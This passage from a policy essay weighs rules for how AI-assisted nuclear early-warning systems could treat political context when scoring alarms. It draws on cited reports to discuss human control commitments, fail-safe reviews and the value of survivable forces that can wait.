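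In exchange, propaganda, forged videos and mistaken analysts cannot change the score. An adversary would have to jam, blind or deceive the sensors themselves. Officers would mainly have to trust the engineers' figures for detection and false alarms, and testing can at least check the false-alarm rate. Engineers could also write the rule as fixed instructions. As Messmer explains, such systems follow the same logic every time, whereas people may be unable to explain or reproduce a neural network's output. A language model would be a poor choice for this rule because it has already learned about politics from its training data.

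A rule that excludes political context from the score would be hard to maintain in a crisis. Leaders who know that an ultimatum is about to expire are unlikely to accept a score that ignores it, and will probably adjust the score in their heads. In that case, it would be safer to give them a score designed to account for political context.

### Separate displays

With separate displays, the software reports only that the alarm is 10,000 times as likely with an attack as without one. People supply the prior probability of an attack, much as Zlotnick suggested for intelligence analysts.

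This greatly reduces the risk of counting the crisis twice, because the displayed number does not include it. But an officer who forgets the prior could read "10,000 times as likely" as near certainty. The display could help by translating the ratio into the belief a person would have needed before the alarm:

| Chance of attack after the alarm | Chance needed beforehand, per half-hour | The same if false alarms are ten times as common |
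|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 11 |

A chance of 1 in 100 per half-hour amounts to expecting an attack within about two days. A president may find it easier to say whether they expected that before the telephone rang than to judge a ratio of 10,000.

This rule's weakness is that people may choose a bad prior under pressure. If their crisis prior is wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, they will put the chance of attack anywhere between 3% and 97%. Analysts could reduce the pressure by writing down a prior each day, before any alarm, and displaying it beside the ratio. But another display would give leaders more to process. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis.

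An adversary could still use false context, but it would have to deceive people as well as software. Colleagues may notice a forgery, but they may also share a mistaken belief, as Israeli analysts did in 1973. The officers would need to trust one another's political judgement as well as the engineers' ratio.

### Letting context only lower the score

The American physicist Richard Garwin complained that the warning system leaves a leader "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". Sankaran, who quotes him, proposed an algorithm that would look for evidence that an alert was false and present the case for restraint. Engineers would train it on past false alarms, and it would examine the alert from several perspectives besides the technical one. Sankaran hoped it could give leaders an alternative explanation like the one Petrov found for himself.

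A stricter rule would let political context lower the score but never raise it. A score of 3% would fall to 0.1% in a calm period and stay at 3% in a crisis. This rule would make people less likely to believe a false alarm but more likely to dismiss a real attack.

The score depends heavily on which prior the software starts from. If it started from the crisis prior, the score would be 50% in a crisis and 0.1% in calm times, the same as with full weighting. If it started from the calm prior, the score would be 0.1% in both cases. A promise never to raise the score therefore means little unless officials specify the starting prior.

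Sankaran's algorithm also could not lower the probability of an attack every time and still provide useful evidence. Suppose it finds good reasons for doubt in 90% of false alarms and 30% of real attacks. If it finds such reasons during the crisis, the chance of attack falls from 50% to 25%. If it finds none, the chance should rise to 88%, because it usually finds reasons to doubt a false alarm. A display that showed only the reductions would leave out the evidence for an attack.

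Forged threats would have no effect under this rule, but an adversary planning a surprise attack would have a reason to offer false reassurance first, for example by holding a friendly summit. Commanders responsible for retaliation would also have to trust software designed to doubt attacks, and they might learn to ignore it.

### Putting a cap on the prior

A cap on the prior lets political context affect the assessment within limits. In this example, analysts can set the prior anywhere between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, so the alarm scores no more than 9% in a crisis, however frightening the news is.

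The cap is most useful when tension has reinforced itself. In the most extreme crisis spiral considered earlier, a single alarm brought the posterior to 99%, whereas the cap would hold the score at 9%. It would also stop a forged video from raising the score any further. The lower limit protects against the opposite mistake by keeping the prior above zero, however good the news is.

However, in a real crisis the sensors would have to supply ten times as much evidence to reach the same score. If the radar and an independent satellite both reported an attack, the capped score would be 91% instead of 99%. The rule therefore makes officers less likely to believe false alarms in a crisis, but also more likely to doubt a genuine attack.

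An adversary who knew about the cap could provoke enough tension to keep the prior at the cap for months. Its real preparations would then add nothing to the score. Officials might also want to raise the cap during a war between nuclear powers, when 1 in 100,000 could be far too low. But a spiral is most dangerous during such a war, so it would be safer to decide beforehand who may raise the cap and on what evidence.

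Analysts could move the odds by a factor of at most 100, so officers would not have to trust them completely. Officers would still have to trust the officials who chose that limit without any record of nuclear attacks to guide them.

### Using context only to order checks

Under the last rule, political context changes the response to an alarm but not the score. In a crisis, the software might request satellite data sooner, search for notices of rocket launches, compare the warning message with the raw sensor readings and bring in more senior staff.

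*AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), from RSIS, an international studies school in Singapore, argues that AI could speed up warnings without helping leaders understand what they mean. China's military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, for instance, could have been a political signal, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war. Leaders may take precautions before they know which explanation is right. Those precautions can change the situation they are trying to understand, which is a reason to separate checks from other responses.

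RSIS suggests four questions to ask before acting on an AI-enabled warning:

- Can others see the response?
- Can leaders reverse it if later information changes the assessment?
- Does it create commitments that are hard to undo?
- Does it narrow their options before they are confident of what is happening?

Reading data from a satellite already overhead passes all four tests. Extra reconnaissance flights might not, because an adversary could see them as a search for targets.

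Checks can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose the satellite misses 1 real attack in 100 and rarely gives a false alarm. If the chance of attack in a crisis is 50%, a satellite report of an attack would raise it to 99%, while a satellite view showing no attack would lower it to about 1%. SIPRI recommends training standards that would have operators cross-check several sources and systems, so that they can challenge an AI recommendation.

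Further checks take time, and a missile from a nearby submarine may leave none. In May 2025, India fired cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command centres. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said officials had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. A rule that depended on further checks would have achieved very little in that time. Messmer is more hopeful about early warning in general, because faster analysis by AI could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis.

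An adversary could stir up tension repeatedly to exhaust the crews, or attack in calm times when they check less. It would help if the rules allowed extra checks during a crisis but required the basic ones at all times. Everyone involved would also have to trust that a check would not set off a wider alert. In June 1980, a duty officer called a conference partly to confirm that there was no threat, but the conference still led to military precautions.

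### Whether a person is still in control

Governments have concentrated instead on keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States set out this principle in a joint paper in 2022, and President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed it in 2024. The commander of Russia's land-based missile forces made a less permanent commitment that year, saying that replacing a human in such decisions was "currently impractical".

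In its resolution of 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. According to the United Nations, 118 countries voted for the draft and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The opponents included the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France. Mennesson and Harjani note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained. Three of the opponents had published a very similar principle in 2022.

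A more basic objection is that control over the final decision may mean little if a machine has already interpreted the evidence. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) says it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders relied on AI-generated assessments, or had so little time that they needed AI to keep up. SIPRI similarly sees a greater danger in decision aids generally undermining the conditions people need to exercise judgement than in their removing people from the process.

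Under full weighting, a score of 50% shown to a president already includes a thousandfold increase in the odds because of the crisis. A president who accepts the score leaves most of the political judgement to whoever set the prior, but adjusting it for the crisis would count the crisis twice.

Conventional weapons provide some evidence that a human operator is not enough to prevent errors. Messmer points out that American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with operators involved. Keating cites reports that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members as targets, despite evidence that it was wrong in up to 10% of cases.

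One reply is that leaders have never judged the raw data themselves. Presidents had to rely on NORAD's reports of "high confidence," which could already include strategic intelligence, but they could ask NORAD's commander for the reasons. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, said there had always been bad intelligence officers who failed to explain their uncertainty. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

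Another reply is that people can exercise control in advance by deciding how the software will treat context. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which Su and colleagues quote, similarly calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not require continuous control. This is a good defence of a written cap, which officials have chosen and can explain, but a poor one of a neural network that learned its own weight for political news, because nobody chose that weight.

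In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out. Assessing an alarm is surely one of those actions, so the commitment could be stricter than it first appears. But it is unclear whether an officer who reads a finished score would satisfy it. Su and colleagues found that governments have yet to define fully which actions must stay in human hands, and they cite experts who say that without benchmarks such commitments are "little more than an illusion of safety". Some non-nuclear states object to such promises because they might legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons.

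A more practical answer is to show the score with and without politics. In the crisis, the screen would display both scores, 3% and 50%, along with both priors and the name of the person or office responsible for the crisis prior. The president could then see that the difference comes from politics and ask about it, though this would not help much if there were no time to ask.

### What a fail-safe review could examine

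Independent reviewers with access to secret information could see which rule a government uses, even though the public cannot. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes such reviews as periodic, comprehensive examinations of a country's nuclear weapon systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. A government can conduct one without negotiating with anyone.

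The United States is the only country known to have conducted a nuclear fail-safe review. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) describes a first review from 1990 to 1992, after which the Navy added coded locks to its Trident submarine missiles. Congress required a second in the defence act for 2022. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, the Pentagon said the second review would cover the systems for tactical warning and attack assessment, and its aims included preventing nuclear use after a false warning. How those systems treat political context would fit within that scope.

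The results of the second review are not public, and accounts differ on whether Congress has been briefed on them. NTI says the reviewers finished in 2024 and Congress received a briefing. Berghofer, writing in October 2025, assumed that Congress had not yet received one.

NTI now wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct reviews that take account of AI. It argues that some assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that testing can adequately validate them. Su and colleagues also want future reviews to consider technical failures in AI models and threats to information security.

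To check how the software handles political context, reviewers could ask what prior it uses, who can change that prior and when old information expires. They could also run the same radar data with calm news and then with alarming news, and compare the scores. A secret review can do little to reassure the public or an adversary, but it could reveal a weight that nobody intended.

A warning system that weighs political context has no obviously safe setting for when that information stops arriving. If the default is calm, officers may dismiss a real attack, and if it is crisis, they may believe a false alarm. The US Air Force had a safe default in a plan it called "fail safe" in 1958. Bombers could take off on alert but needed a specific order to continue to their targets, so they would turn back if communications failed. Turning back was safe because the bombers could wait for another order.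 Missiles that can survive an attack would also let leaders wait.

### Why forces that can wait make every rule safer

Under the threshold formula used earlier, the less leaders lose by waiting, the surer they must be of an attack before they launch. Missiles that can survive an attack reduce the loss from waiting.

| Harm from a mistaken launch, compared with the harm from waiting | Probability of attack needed to launch |
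|---|---|
| 100 times as great | 99% |
| 1,000 times as great | 99.9% |
| 10,000 times as great | 99.99% |

With full weight on political context, alarms from two independent sensors during a crisis raise the score just to the first threshold, short of the others. If waiting had no disadvantage, no score short of certainty would justify launching before the first explosion. The choice of rule would then affect only precautions, such as whom to telephone and which sensors to check. A mistaken prior could still cause trouble, but would be much less likely to cause a launch.

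Countries differ in how long they can wait before responding to an alarm. SIPRI notes that Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, while France has no launch-on-warning policy. China and India have typically stored warheads away from their launchers in peacetime, which slows a mistaken response. But Su and colleagues report American claims that China may be moving toward launch on warning, and arguments that India is developing the ability to do it. They find that states with launch-on-warning postures seem to be holding to them more firmly.

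Rautenbach lists a change of nuclear posture among the potentially useful remedies for the risks of machine learning. The case for such a change is older than modern AI. Sankaran quotes Fred Iklé, an American defence strategist, as saying that only a fool would claim "a totally reliable and safe launch on warning posture" was possible.

The main objection to waiting is that forces may not survive, or that an attack may kill the leaders who could order retaliation, as Blair feared. AI could make forces more vulnerable by helping an adversary find submarines and mobile missiles. A 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, argued for mobile land-based missiles partly because submarines might become easier to detect. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, while smaller ones may become more vulnerable.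 If so, Russia and the United States are among the countries best able to wait, even though both keep the option of launching on warning.

Political context would still matter if leaders waited. After a single nuclear explosion, they would have to work out who was responsible, and a crisis could lead them to blame the wrong country. But leaders whose forces could survive an attack would have time to examine the evidence and speak to the other government before responding.
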